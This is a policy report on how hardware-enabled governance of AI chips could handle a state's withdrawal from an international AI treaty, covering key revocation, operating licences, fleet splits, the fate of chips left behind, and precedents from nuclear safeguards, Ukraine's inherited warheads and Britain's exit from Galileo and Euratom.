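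Signing devices of this kind would be especially useful at an exit, because the remaining members will want to know what the departing state has signed. A signature proves that a state signed a file, but proving that it did *not* sign one would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds the private key, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The remaining members could ask to see the device's log before the withdrawal takes effect. If the departing state refused, or had ever held a copy of its key outside the device, they should assume that secret extensions exist.

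If chips cannot return to earlier firmware, a departing state can also delay installing a restriction until its rivals have installed it, which temporarily leaves it the only state able to do what the new rules forbid. Members can counter this by distributing each ruleset weeks before its start date, so that all the chips switch together. A state that had not installed the ruleset by then would have to explain why its chips were still reporting the old version.

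Chips can limit the misuse of operating licences by rejecting any licence that runs for more than a fixed time. Without this check, if one approver's signature is enough for a licence, a departing state could spend its notice period signing licences for its own chips that run for years. Where others must also sign, it could ask for unusually long licences just before announcing its departure. If a state's authority ends on 1 June and the limit is 90 days, a licence signed on 31 May runs out on 29 August. With a limit of 30 days, it runs out on 30 June.

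The limit must cover the total duration of licences signed in advance as well as the duration of each one, since a state could otherwise sign twelve consecutive monthly licences in one afternoon. To prevent this, each chip could generate a random number when it needs a licence and accept only a licence that contains that number. Nobody could then sign a licence in advance, because the chip would not yet have generated the number. A departing state that can sign alone could still sign a licence for each new request, so this works only in combination with deleting its key.

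All these limits depend on the chip's clock. If an owner could slow the clock, or stop it by cutting the power, a short licence would last much longer. The clock therefore needs its own power supply inside the sealed enclosure, or the chip must lock whenever it cannot tell how long it has been off.

### How a chip stops accepting a key

A chip can store its list of trusted keys in rewritable memory or in fuses. Rewritable memory is convenient because an ordinary update can remove the departing state's key and a later one can restore it. But an attacker who could restore the memory's old contents would also restore the key. Fuses are tiny links on the chip that an electric current can permanently break, so a change recorded in them cannot be undone.

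Nobody can erase a key recorded in fuses, but the designers can add one extra fuse, called a revocation bit, for each key. To revoke a key, the chip blows the matching fuse. Code that nobody can alter checks this bit each time the chip starts and rejects any firmware signed with a revoked key. Adding new approvers requires spare key positions, so the designers must decide before manufacture how many to include.

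Revoking the departing state's key is useless if the chip's owner can reinstall firmware from before the exit, because that firmware would still require the state's signature and accept its licences. Each firmware version therefore has a security number, and fuses on the chip record the lowest number it may load. Once the new firmware has proved reliable, the chip raises this minimum, which can't be lowered again.

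Caliptra, an open-source security module for data-centre chips, lets a manufacturer retire one of its own signing keys, for example if a thief has copied it. Under its public specification, fuses hold a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys, revocation bits for those keys, and a minimum security number for firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers could extend Caliptra into a guarantee processor. In an arrangement among states, the chip would also need logic to decide whether enough of the other approvers had ordered the revocation.

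Permanent revocation also conflicts with a state's right to withdraw its notice of departure. The members could drop the key from the rewritable list on the day the departure takes effect and break the fuse some weeks later, after checking that chips accept the new list. A state that returned later would need a new key and one of the spare positions.

### When only part of the fleet changes

Some chips will miss the removal order because they are in storage, under repair or on a ship, and some owners will refuse to install it. Chips without the update will still require signatures from A, B and C, while updated chips will require signatures from only A and B.

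Without update lifetimes, this split could last as long as the hardware. The chips that missed the order would keep running under the old rules and reject every ruleset that A and B signed without C, so the two groups' rules would differ more with each new ruleset. Nobody would notice this from the chips' behaviour, because they would seem to work normally.

With a three-month lifetime, every chip that missed the order would lock or drop to its baseline within three months, unless someone had signed an extension for it. Its owner would then have to install the removal order before the chip could accept the new ruleset. Chips must therefore be able to install updates while locked, and the remaining approvers must keep every past removal order available so that a chip returning from two years in storage can install them in sequence. However, the government of the state that left may not want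 the new ruleset on the locked chips in its territory.

A more dangerous split arises if former members of a split-key arrangement have rebuilt the governance key. The remaining holders can still sign an order for chips to trust a new key, but the former members can sign a rival order that names a key of their own. Each chip will follow whichever order its owner installs first. To avoid this, the members could create a separate recovery key whose only power is to replace the governance key. They would split it with a higher threshold and use it rarely, which would leave few chances to steal its shares. The drawback, again, is that with a higher threshold, fewer departures would make the key unusable.

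### How long the internet takes to change a trusted key

Nobody has changed a trusted key across a fleet of governed AI chips, but engineers have twice changed one across the internet. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names, can detect forged answers. The signatures all trace back to a single root key, and every resolver that checks them must already hold the public half of that key.

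ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, first put a root key into use in 2010. It planned to replace the key on 11 October 2017 but postponed the change because of confusing signals from the root servers (ICANN, *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps*, 2018). It replaced the key on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and nothing close to the threshold ICANN had set for reversing the change.

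APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives the key's intended working life as nominally five years, but the second change came eight years after the first. The pandemic kept people from attending the ceremonies where they handle the key. The engineers also generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the secure devices holding it were nearing the end of their life. They generated another in 2024, and the table shows what followed. The dates come mainly from *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a schedule kept by IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, and from IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024).

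| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Engineers generate the new key |
| 24 July 2024 | IANA publishes it for software makers |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the DNS, signed with the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically can start to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
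| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key |

The new key took 898 days to go from generation to use, and the whole process will take three years. The day before they generated it, officials at the same ceremony replaced two of the people who hold shares of the key protecting its backups, and issued new cards. That change took only a day because it didn't require updating any resolvers.

Most of the 898 days were optional. A resolver that updates automatically trusts a new key only after seeing it, signed with the old one, for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an attacker with a forged key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for more than a month. ICANN allowed 21 months between publishing the key in the DNS and using it, to give software makers and operators time to prepare.

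Even so, some systems didn't adopt the new key. ICANN said in July 2026 that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it, almost the same pattern as in 2018. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone ahead as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption but described two failures. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older had stopped resolving signed domains, which left emails undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key.

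These devices failed within days, because their operators could not use signed names until they installed the new key. Resolvers may store the old key list for up to two days, which accounts for some delay. Chips with update lifetimes would behave similarly, but over months. Chips without update lifetimes would show no sign of trouble.

As an illustration, if 5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts missed a removal order, the departed state would keep its authority over about a million chips. A key arrangement should do better than DNSSEC, because it would have a register of its chips and could make them lock if they did not update, while ICANN cannot list the resolvers that depend on its key. But a departing state might try to obstruct the removal, whereas nobody was trying to obstruct ICANN.

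Chips could use a version of the 30-day rule as a safeguard against forged removal orders. The approvers would have a month to spot an order they had not signed and to warn chip owners. If a chip can take three months to fetch the order and then waits another month, removal takes about four months. That would use up all of Finke's proposed notice period but leave eight months of MIRI's 12.

The overlap that made the DNSSEC changes safe is harder to copy. ICANN keeps the old root key on the list for three months after it stops signing, and in 2018 it was ready to go back to the old key if too many users lost service. If the members of a chip arrangement kept a departed state's key on the list for three months, that state could keep using it. Their overlap would have to come before the exit. They would load the new list of approvers onto every chip during the notice period and set it to take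 effect on the day the state leaves. If the new list then failed, they could not safely restore the old one, so they would need a second list ready that also leaves out the departed state.

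## What happens to the chips on the departing state's territory

After a state leaves, it no longer helps to sign rulesets or operating licences, but the governed chips in its data centres still depend on them. The remaining holders can let those chips lock, restrict them to a limited range of work, keep them under the common rules or release them. They can also demand that the state give up the chips, or go after them by force.

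No governed chips exist yet, so the comparison uses an invented case. A state has 100,000 governed chips. About 60,000 run finished AI models for the public, and 40,000 do training and research. Rulesets and licences both last three months. The state gives 12 months' notice, and the chips' owners get a final set of licences on its last day of membership.

| Outcome | Month 0 (notice) | Month 12 (exit) | Month 15 |
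|---|---|---|---|
| Licences lapse and chips lock | 100,000 run | 100,000 run | None run |
| Chips fall back to a baseline ruleset | 100,000 run | 100,000 run | 60,000 serve approved models; 40,000 work only in small clusters |
| Chips stay under the members' rules | 100,000 run | 100,000 run | 100,000 run, if owners install the new ruleset |
| Members release the chips | 100,000 run | 100,000 run without limits | 100,000 run without limits |
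| State removes or destroys the chips | 100,000 run | None run | None run |
| Other states seize or attack the chips | 100,000 run | 100,000 run, unless others act early | At most those that the action missed |

The signers could make the departing state's chips lock earlier, at month 12, by issuing them only licences that expire on the day of exit during the last quarter. The departing state would object that it was still a full member and that everyone else's licences lasted longer. The treaty should settle in advance whether the signers may do this.

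### Chips that lock

The remaining signers could lock a departed state's chips without entering its territory by no longer approving their licences. Scher and colleagues suggest this in the notes to their draft agreement for MIRI, as an option for parties that worry about withdrawals. Manufacturers would build every new AI chip with a hardware lock that lets the chip keep operating only with several parties' approval.

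The same notes also describe killswitches that American and Chinese officials could install in each other's large clusters, allowing either country to permanently shut down the other's. Licences work better for an exit, because a chip's owner can block a command to stop but cannot forge a missing licence. Withholding a licence is also reversible, so a state that rejoined could have its data centres running again within days.

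Locking the chips stops everything running on them at once, including hospital software, banks' fraud checks and scientific simulations. The state in the example has 15 months from its notice to move essential services to ordinary processors or foreign data centres. Because a licence can apply to a single device, the signers could also keep licensing a few thousand chips for hospitals if inspectors could confirm what those chips were doing.

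The departing state would probably try to defeat the locks, and its prospects would depend on the kind of weakness it found. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between physical tampering, which is slow because each chip must be worked on individually, and a firmware flaw, which could free a very large number of chips quickly. If one technician could convert one chip a day, 100 technicians would need 1,000 days to convert 100,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival blocs could design the protective enclosures for each other's chips. A departing state would then have to defeat an enclosure designed by its rival.

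A departing state could also keep its chips running more quietly, by saving up licensed use before it leaves. If a chip's licence is measured by the work done instead of by a clock, its owner can do this by leaving the chip idle, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A state planning to leave would have good reason to do so throughout its notice period.

An ally among the signers might also keep issuing licences in secret. Hardware evidence of what each state has signed would help here too. Petrie and colleagues point out that if states could prove they had issued no licence for a given device, the others would know it was idle, even where inspectors could not go.

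### Chips on a baseline ruleset

If the chips have a baseline, their last licence still expires on the same day, but they can keep doing a limited range of work. Nobody has to act at that point, because the designers decided years earlier what the chips could do without a licence. How much use of the chips the departing state keeps depends on that decision.

Petrie and colleagues describe a generous version, in which the authorities sign the most popular models and other common workloads as safe. Most chips that serve models could then run permanently without a licence, and owners would apply for one only to develop something new. In the example, the public would notice little at month 15, because the 60,000 chips would keep serving the same models. The services would slowly become outdated, though, because nobody would approve new models for them.

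The other 40,000 chips could work only in small groups. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the amount above which their draft prohibits training. If the baseline capped clusters at 16 chips, the state would have 2,500 clusters, each of little use for training a large model. It could try to combine many small, separately trained models into one large system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, but they do not think the chips could easily detect it.

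A baseline could instead slow every chip down. Ansari describes a proposal from the American research organisation RAND under which chips fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance when a licence expires. The fleet would do the work of 1,000 full-speed chips, which is far too little for the public services. Yet if the slowed chips could still work together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. A limit on cluster size therefore does more than a limit on speed to prevent dangerous training, and harms ordinary users less.

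The weak point is the list of approved workloads. Petrie and colleagues warn that states that can approve their own workloads could undermine the common rules. A departing state with that power would use its notice period to approve everything it might later want to run, and those approvals could not be revoked. The remaining holders also could not withdraw their own approval if a model later turned out to be dangerous.

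### Chips that stay under the members' rules

If an arrangement doesn't use operating licences, a departing state's chips go on enforcing the treaty's rules by default, even though the treaty no longer binds the state. This happens because the signers write one ruleset for all chips. Aarne and Petrie say one of the main advantages of a shared ruleset is that no participant can suddenly abandon it, since no participant can rewrite the rules alone.

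The remaining holders sign a new ruleset every three months for their own chips, and owners in the departed state can install the same file to keep public services running without a break. If the government forbids the installation of these foreign rules, the country's data centres shut down when the old ruleset expires.

The departing state would have no say in the next ruleset. The remaining holders could require each chip to confirm its location by exchanging signals with an approved server, and then approve no server near that state. So even if the chips stayed under common rules, the remaining holders could lock them at any renewal. Petrie and colleagues accept that governments may see even a jointly agreed ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. A government that had left would have a much stronger complaint.

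A small country that left for domestic reasons and wanted to keep its data centres might still accept. To make this easier, the members could sign a long-lived copy of the rules in force on the day of exit, valid for perhaps two years. The state would then face no new foreign rules, but its chips would also get no security fixes.

### Chips that the members release

The remaining holders could sign an update that gives the departing state control of the chips by replacing everyone else's keys with its own. The owners could install the update in a day without interrupting services, and the departing state would have no reason to resist.

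Other members would have reason to object to releasing the chips from shared control. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 unrestricted H100s working at the same efficiency would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. The members could not undo the release, because the chips would no longer accept their signatures. It would also set a precedent for the next state that wanted to leave. Release seems reasonable only for a small number of ageing chips, or as part of a settlement in which the state accepts inspections.

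It could also happen without anyone choosing it, if each chip's licence came from the government of the country where the chip operates. Aarne and Petrie describe this option as a way to control domestic misuse.

### Removal or destruction before the exit

MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters or disable them before it leaves, rather than letting the chips expire. Clusters moved out of the country must go under control that the Executive Council approves. The requirement covers any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, as well as other assets that could help create superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced chips.

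The agreement's technical body and members of the council oversee the work. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, only the treaty's agency handles oversight and approval, so a departing United States or China could not supervise itself.

Under other articles of the draft, a member must announce a transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead, the technical body must approve it, and inspectors may watch. Chips are destroyed under supervision. A broken chip counts as a working one until its destruction is certified, so a state cannot write off part of its stock as defective.

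The state in the example would have to move or destroy about 275 chips a day for a year, or about 1,100 a day if it waited until the last quarter. Public services would begin to fail while it was still a member, which makes this the hardest outcome for civilians. It also weakens a state's right to take back its notice. If the government changed its mind in month 11, it could recover chips stored abroad but not destroyed ones. The inspectors should therefore ship the chips out first and destroy none until the end.

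Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses, although some nuclear supply agreements let the supplier demand material back. They justify the duties by arguing that if one state left to race for superintelligence, others could follow. A state that withdrew would, in their words, "forgo the right to AI infrastructure".

The exemption for small clusters lets a member keep sets of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, provided nobody combines them. That condition lapses when the state withdraws, and a state that then connected 100 such sets could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week.

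Removal makes most sense for today's chips, which lack locks that could withstand a state's covert attempts to break them. Scher and colleagues think such locks are two to five years of development away. For chips that had them, Aarne and Petrie's ruleset would bind the departing state even if the chips stayed on its territory. Removing the chips would then be a backup in case the state defeated the guarantee processors.

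The slow exit that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which a state makes its own ungoverned chips, is harder for the other members to counter. If the state in the example made 2,000 of these chips a month from the day it left, it would have 6,000 by month 15 and would replace its whole fleet in a little over four years, which would at least give the other members time to react.

MIRI's draft would also take the manufacturing equipment, which would stop the departing state from making new chips. But the state would lose far more, because the same machines make processors for phones and ordinary computers. A country with a large chip industry seems very unlikely to agree to dismantle it as a condition of leaving. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that members could spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make the chips alone. MIRI similarly argues that chips in states outside its agreement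 would break down and become obsolete, and that those states could not easily replace them while the Dutch firm ASML remained the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

Members could also avoid the problem by keeping their chips outside their own territory. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The departing state would have no police or soldiers there to resist. But the host government would gain power over every member's data centres, and few armed forces would run their systems in another country.

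### Seizure and attack

Under MIRI's draft, a former member that races for superintelligence still faces "Protective Actions", which any party may take. MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling the hardware. The draft also allows military strikes on AI hardware. Its precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors and the strikes on Iran in June 2025.

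The draft tries to limit this power. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Parties also agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate. However, a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise, so the clause would do least to prevent retaliation after an exit.

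Strikes could take effect within hours. Scher and colleagues expect that attackers could shut down data centres without much collateral damage, although many are near cities. This estimate applies more to people nearby than to people who depend on the data centres' services, who would not have 15 months to prepare. The departing state could defend its data centres or disperse the chips before anyone acted. MIRI's draft makes dispersal harder by gathering chips at declared sites, partly so that others can disable them.

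Working locks would remove most of the reason for an attack. In the example, every chip would enforce the rules until it stopped, and all of them would stop by month 15. An attack before then would make sense only with good evidence that the state had defeated its guarantee processors or had a large stock of ungoverned chips.

### Who should be able to switch off a country's chips

Ansari argues that the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely is political, because whoever held that power would have leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Ansari rates the technology as needing research and development and its political prospects as "speculative".

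Supporters of locks reply that several states can share the power. But if one state's signature is enough for a licence, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, then any one of the eight remaining signers could keep all 100,000 chips running for the departing state. If a licence needed five of the eight signatures, four refusals would lock the chips, and one state acting alone could neither keep them running nor lock them.

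A majority rule of this kind seems the best compromise for exits, but nobody has worked it out in detail. Ansari notes that designs for distributed disablement are still conceptual. In the related idea of requiring joint approval for training runs, it is still unclear what should happen when a signer does not respond.

Another response to the objection is a guaranteed baseline, which limits what the signers can take away. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights and add that states might accept majority voting more readily if the worst result of losing a vote were a return to the baseline. But they expect that major states would not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. The baseline would therefore reassure smaller countries, which mostly want to run models, much more than the United States or China. Aarne and Petrie also propose confining enforcement to specialised AI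 chips, so an exit would at least not affect people's personal devices.

### Owners and compensation

Governments negotiate the exit, but companies own most of the chips. MIRI's draft allows private owners to keep theirs in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest that when a country first gathers its chips into such facilities, its government could buy them or offer owners incentives such as cheap electricity. They add that the US government could take the chips under the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires fair compensation. The draft's article on withdrawal does not mention owners or payment.

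Compensating the chips' owners would be expensive but manageable. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would be worth about $3.1 billion when new and less each year afterwards. It is harder to decide who should pay. If the departing government orders companies to hand over their chips, it is naturally the one to pay. Responsibility is less clear if foreign signers let the licences lapse, because no one has taken the chips and the owners have no contract with the signers.

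Members could settle this in advance by requiring every sales contract for a governed chip to state that the chip's licence depends on the host country's membership. Buyers would then know the risk, and chips in a country that seemed likely to leave would sell for less.

Cloud companies from the remaining member states have the best option. They can ask permission to ship their chips home, where the chips will work again as soon as the signers license them. The departing government may try to keep the chips, since it is about to lose computing power. The signers could refuse to license confiscated chips, so the government would gain at most three months' use. The companies would still lose their property, and their customers in other countries would lose service.

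Local owners could sell their chips abroad on the same terms. MIRI's draft appears to allow this, since it lets intact chips leave the country. Resale would compensate the owners without public money, but they would get less than full price if 100,000 chips came onto the market before a known deadline. An agency that bought the chips at a price fixed in the treaty and resold them over several years would protect the owners better.

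The treaty would also need a rule for the opposite case, in which a company from the departing state owns chips in a member's territory. MIRI's draft requires removal only from the departing state's territory, so those chips could keep running under inspection. The company could then use them to serve customers at home, which would reduce the loss to the public without giving the departing government any chips to seize.

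## Precedents for equipment left behind by an exit

States have previously ended arrangements for sharing reactors, nuclear warheads and satellite ground stations, and in those cases we can say who held the keys, who held the hardware, who paid and how long the separation took.

### Why most safeguards end with membership

IAEA safeguards take two main legal forms, which have different effects when a state leaves the NPT. NPT members without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive agreement, based on a model called INFCIRC/153, that covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, including any it acquires later. The NPT requires these states to accept inspections, and the model agreement stays in force only while the state is a party to the treaty, so the inspections lose their legal basis when the state leaves.

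An older form of safeguards agreement, based on a model called INFCIRC/66, covers particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel. Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, notes that India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, have agreements of this kind. According to Goldschmidt (2015), in *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, such an agreement can end only if the state returns the items or sends them to another country, or if they become unusable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. These conditions apply whether or not the state belongs to the NPT.

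The draft AI treaty on If Anyone Builds It would give a departing state much the same choice for its large chip clusters, but only until the day the state leaves. An item-specific agreement, by contrast, lets the state keep the equipment under inspection for as long as the equipment works.

### North Korea's Soviet reactor

North Korea has had both kinds of agreement. It joined the IAEA in 1974, and in 1977 it accepted safeguards on a research reactor at Yongbyon that the Soviet Union had supplied. The Soviet Union wanted the reactor inspected, according to Carrel-Billiard and Wing.

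The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 20 July 1977 between the Agency* (1977) contains the terms. North Korea promised not to use the reactor, its Soviet fuel or any material produced with them for a military purpose. The promise covered "subsequent generations" of that material, including plutonium bred from earlier plutonium. Safeguards also applied to any other plant in the country while it held any of this material. North Korea and the IAEA each paid their own costs. The agreement has no fixed end date and does not mention the NPT. It lasts until the IAEA has ended safeguards on all the material and on the reactor, which the IAEA must first find is no longer usable.

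North Korea's comprehensive agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the IAEA (1992) suspended the 1977 agreement from the same day. This was routine, because two sets of rules for one reactor would have been pointless. Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for two decades, argues that the comprehensive agreement lapsed when North Korea declared itself out of the NPT in 2003. On that view, the 1977 agreement should then have come back into effect, but the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) still describes it as suspended, on the ground that the comprehensive agreement remains in force.

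The disagreement arises because it is unsettled whether North Korea is still a party to the NPT. Either way, inspectors have a right to see this reactor, under the 1977 agreement if North Korea left and under the comprehensive agreement if it did not, but North Korea does not let them in.

The IAEA saw no sign of the Soviet research reactor running in the year to August 2024. North Korea's plutonium comes mainly from its home-built five-megawatt reactor. The 1977 agreement would cover that reactor only if it held material from the Soviet one. North Korea also built its own uranium enrichment plants, and in September 2026 the IAEA reported another new one at Yongbyon, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. A duty attached to supplied goods can outlast membership, but it doesn't cover what a country makes for itself.

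### Resolution 1887 and Goldschmidt's proposals

After North Korea's exit, Germany and France proposed rules to keep safeguards in force when a state withdraws. The European Union made a similar proposal in 2005, under which all nuclear material, equipment and facilities that a state had developed for peaceful purposes would stay under safeguards and in peaceful use.

The UN Security Council took up part of the idea in *Security Council resolution 1887 (2009)*, which it passed by 15 votes to 0 on 24 September 2009. The resolution urges suppliers to require, as a condition of nuclear exports, that if the buyer later ends its safeguards agreement, inspections continue on everything delivered before then and on nuclear material produced with it. According to the White House's summary, the Council also undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay.

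Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea withdrew, finds two weaknesses in Resolution 1887. The resolution leaves out material and equipment that a country produces at home. It is also not legally binding, because the Security Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace.

Goldschmidt proposes that states sign item-specific safeguards agreements for their sensitive plants while they are still NPT members in good standing. These agreements would stay dormant under the comprehensive one, at almost no cost, and take effect if the state left the treaty. He would begin with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and would have countries such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands sign first, so that nobody could call the rule a punishment for states under suspicion.

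Goldschmidt would require the buyer to sign an item-specific safeguards agreement before anything is shipped, because he thinks it unrealistic to expect a signature from a government that has just expelled the inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, already asks for "effective safeguards in perpetuity" on enrichment and reprocessing technology. But officials from several of its members told Goldschmidt that they meant to require a promise from the buyer to sign the item-specific agreement if its comprehensive one ended.

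A state willing to leave the NPT might also ignore an item-specific agreement. Goldschmidt argues that this would be a plain violation and give the Security Council a legal basis to act, whereas leaving the NPT is lawful and may even look legitimate. A government that wanted to avoid the violation would have to build new plants, which would take time.

North Korea is a partial and discouraging test of the idea. It had a dormant agreement designed to revive on withdrawal, and nobody revived it. The case shows that such an agreement can stay dormant for decades if nobody will rule that the withdrawal happened. However, this one covered only a minor reactor, and the Security Council had far worse conduct to deal with, so an agreement on the main plants would not necessarily have failed.

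Goldschmidt later moved towards measures that the Security Council could adopt ahead of time. In *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal*, Goldschmidt (2020) accepts that nobody can deny states the right to leave and argues for making them less willing to use it. According to Ford in the *Fletcher Forum*, Goldschmidt proposed a binding resolution, not aimed at any particular country, that would widen the IAEA's verification powers over any state it found in breach. The Council has not adopted such a resolution. Ford says the reason is not "a lack of ideas", which seems fair, since the proposals go back to 2004.

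### Rights to demand equipment back

Suppliers can also reserve the right to demand their goods back. American law requires this in most civil nuclear cooperation agreements with countries without nuclear weapons, according to the US Code's *International Activities*. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement, the United States can demand back the material and equipment it supplied and any weapons-usable material produced with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* adds that the president can exempt an agreement from such requirements. Resolution 1887 encourages other suppliers to reserve a similar right.

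There seems to be no known case of a supplier using this right to recover a reactor or its fuel from an unwilling state. A quiet return under diplomatic pressure is possible, but a forced one is hard to imagine, because the core is radioactive once a reactor has run and the government refusing to return it controls the site. Goldschmidt expects that a state that had expelled the IAEA would not return the goods or admit the supplier's inspectors in place of the agency's.

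Suppliers can more easily stop deliveries. American law provides for a halt to nuclear exports if a country tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the government can enforce this at its own ports. As with the oil deliveries to North Korea, a halt does nothing about equipment that has already arrived. Operating licences would fill this gap for chips.

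### The warheads Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in several of the new states. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, meant for long-range missiles and bombers, and roughly 3,000 smaller tactical ones. It had the hardware while someone else had the codes, as a departing state would with locked chips. Unlike that state, Ukraine had not left a functioning arrangement, because the arrangement itself had dissolved.

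Under an agreement signed in Minsk that December, Russia took control of the whole arsenal. According to the Kyiv Post, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan received a veto on the use of the weapons on their territory until they were dismantled, a process the parties hoped to complete by the end of 1994. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says operational control remained in Moscow. Kyiv could not launch the missiles, and its veto depended on Russia's willingness to respect it.

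Moscow removed the tactical warheads from Ukraine in the first half of 1992, according to *The Trilateral Process* (2011). The strategic warheads stayed longer, and control of the bases depended on the loyalty of the people who ran them. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine’s Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime* recounts that about a million troops in Ukraine were formally under oath to Moscow, and the new Ukrainian government set out to win them over.

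When Kyiv took command of the strategic forces, it gained the bases, the missiles and influence over who could approach the warheads, but it could not maintain the warheads alone. The Soviet defence ministry had managed their maintenance centrally. After the change of command, maintenance became confused and the rules on access vague, according to the journal Russia in Global Affairs, which gives a Russian view of the dispute. Emergency work had to take place at the manufacturers' sites in Russia. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of the episode, writes in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today) that of the four former Soviet states with strategic weapons, only Russia could design and produce warheads.

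In December 1992 Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed a right to own all the components of the warheads in Ukraine. Some members of parliament also wanted to seize operational control, and in April 1993, 162 politicians signed a statement with 13 further preconditions, according to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*.

Sources disagree about how close Ukraine came to being able to use the weapons. *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), a Euromaidan Press article critical of the disarmament, cites Western analysts who thought Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and gained complete control within 12 to 18 months. The Belfer Center says more cautiously that Ukraine could have developed the missing elements of a weapons programme in a relatively short time. Ukraine never tried, so neither claim was tested. Even if it had broken the codes, it could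 not yet have replaced the warheads, so it would still have lacked an independent arsenal.

The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents set out the terms in a statement they signed in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to transfer 200 warheads within ten months. Russia sent it 100 tons of fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States agreed to pay Russia $60 million towards the fuel, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ukraine joined the NPT later that year, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, about four and a half years after the Soviet Union ended.

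Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons it could not fire in exchange for fuel, along with security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. The fuel was useful at once, but Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### Britain's exit from Galileo and Euratom

The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the European Union and Euratom, the European body that oversees civil nuclear material. Its membership of both ended on 31 January 2020, and a transition period kept most arrangements in place until the end of that year.

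Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal for anyone with a suitable phone and an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for governments and their armed forces. When Britain left the EU, British users kept the open signal, but Britain lost its place in the encrypted service. British firms had helped to build Galileo and British taxpayers had helped to fund it, but the exit settlement included no refund. The British government studied building its own navigation system and dropped the plan in 2020.

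The EU still had to move equipment out of Britain. A security monitoring centre near Paris protects Galileo, and its back-up was at Swanwick in southern England. The back-up site controls access to the system when the main centre is offline (GPS World, *Galileo center moves from UK to Spain*), so the EU had good reason not to leave it in a non-member's territory. Six countries offered to take it. On 18 January 2018, representatives of the 27 remaining members voted to move it to Spain (European Sources Online, *Galileo Security Monitoring Centre back-up site moves to Spain*).

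The vote to move the centre from Swanwick to Madrid came two years before Britain left. The move looked small, because the Swanwick site was not fully operational and had one full-time employee, compared with up to 30 planned for Madrid. Even so, the EU's space agency did not inaugurate the upgraded Spanish centre until 30 September 2022, four years and eight months after the vote (EUSPA, 2022). The EU also had to give up monitoring stations on two British territories, Ascension Island and the Falkland Islands.

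Britain's withdrawal from Euratom settled ownership more neatly. Under the Euratom treaty, the Community formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil programmes, while companies and other holders have the right to use the material. The withdrawal agreement gave ownership of the material in Britain to whoever already held that right, so power companies became the owners of their fuel. Euratom's cameras, seals and measuring instruments stayed in place and became British property, and Britain agreed to pay the value recorded for them in Euratom's 2020 accounts.

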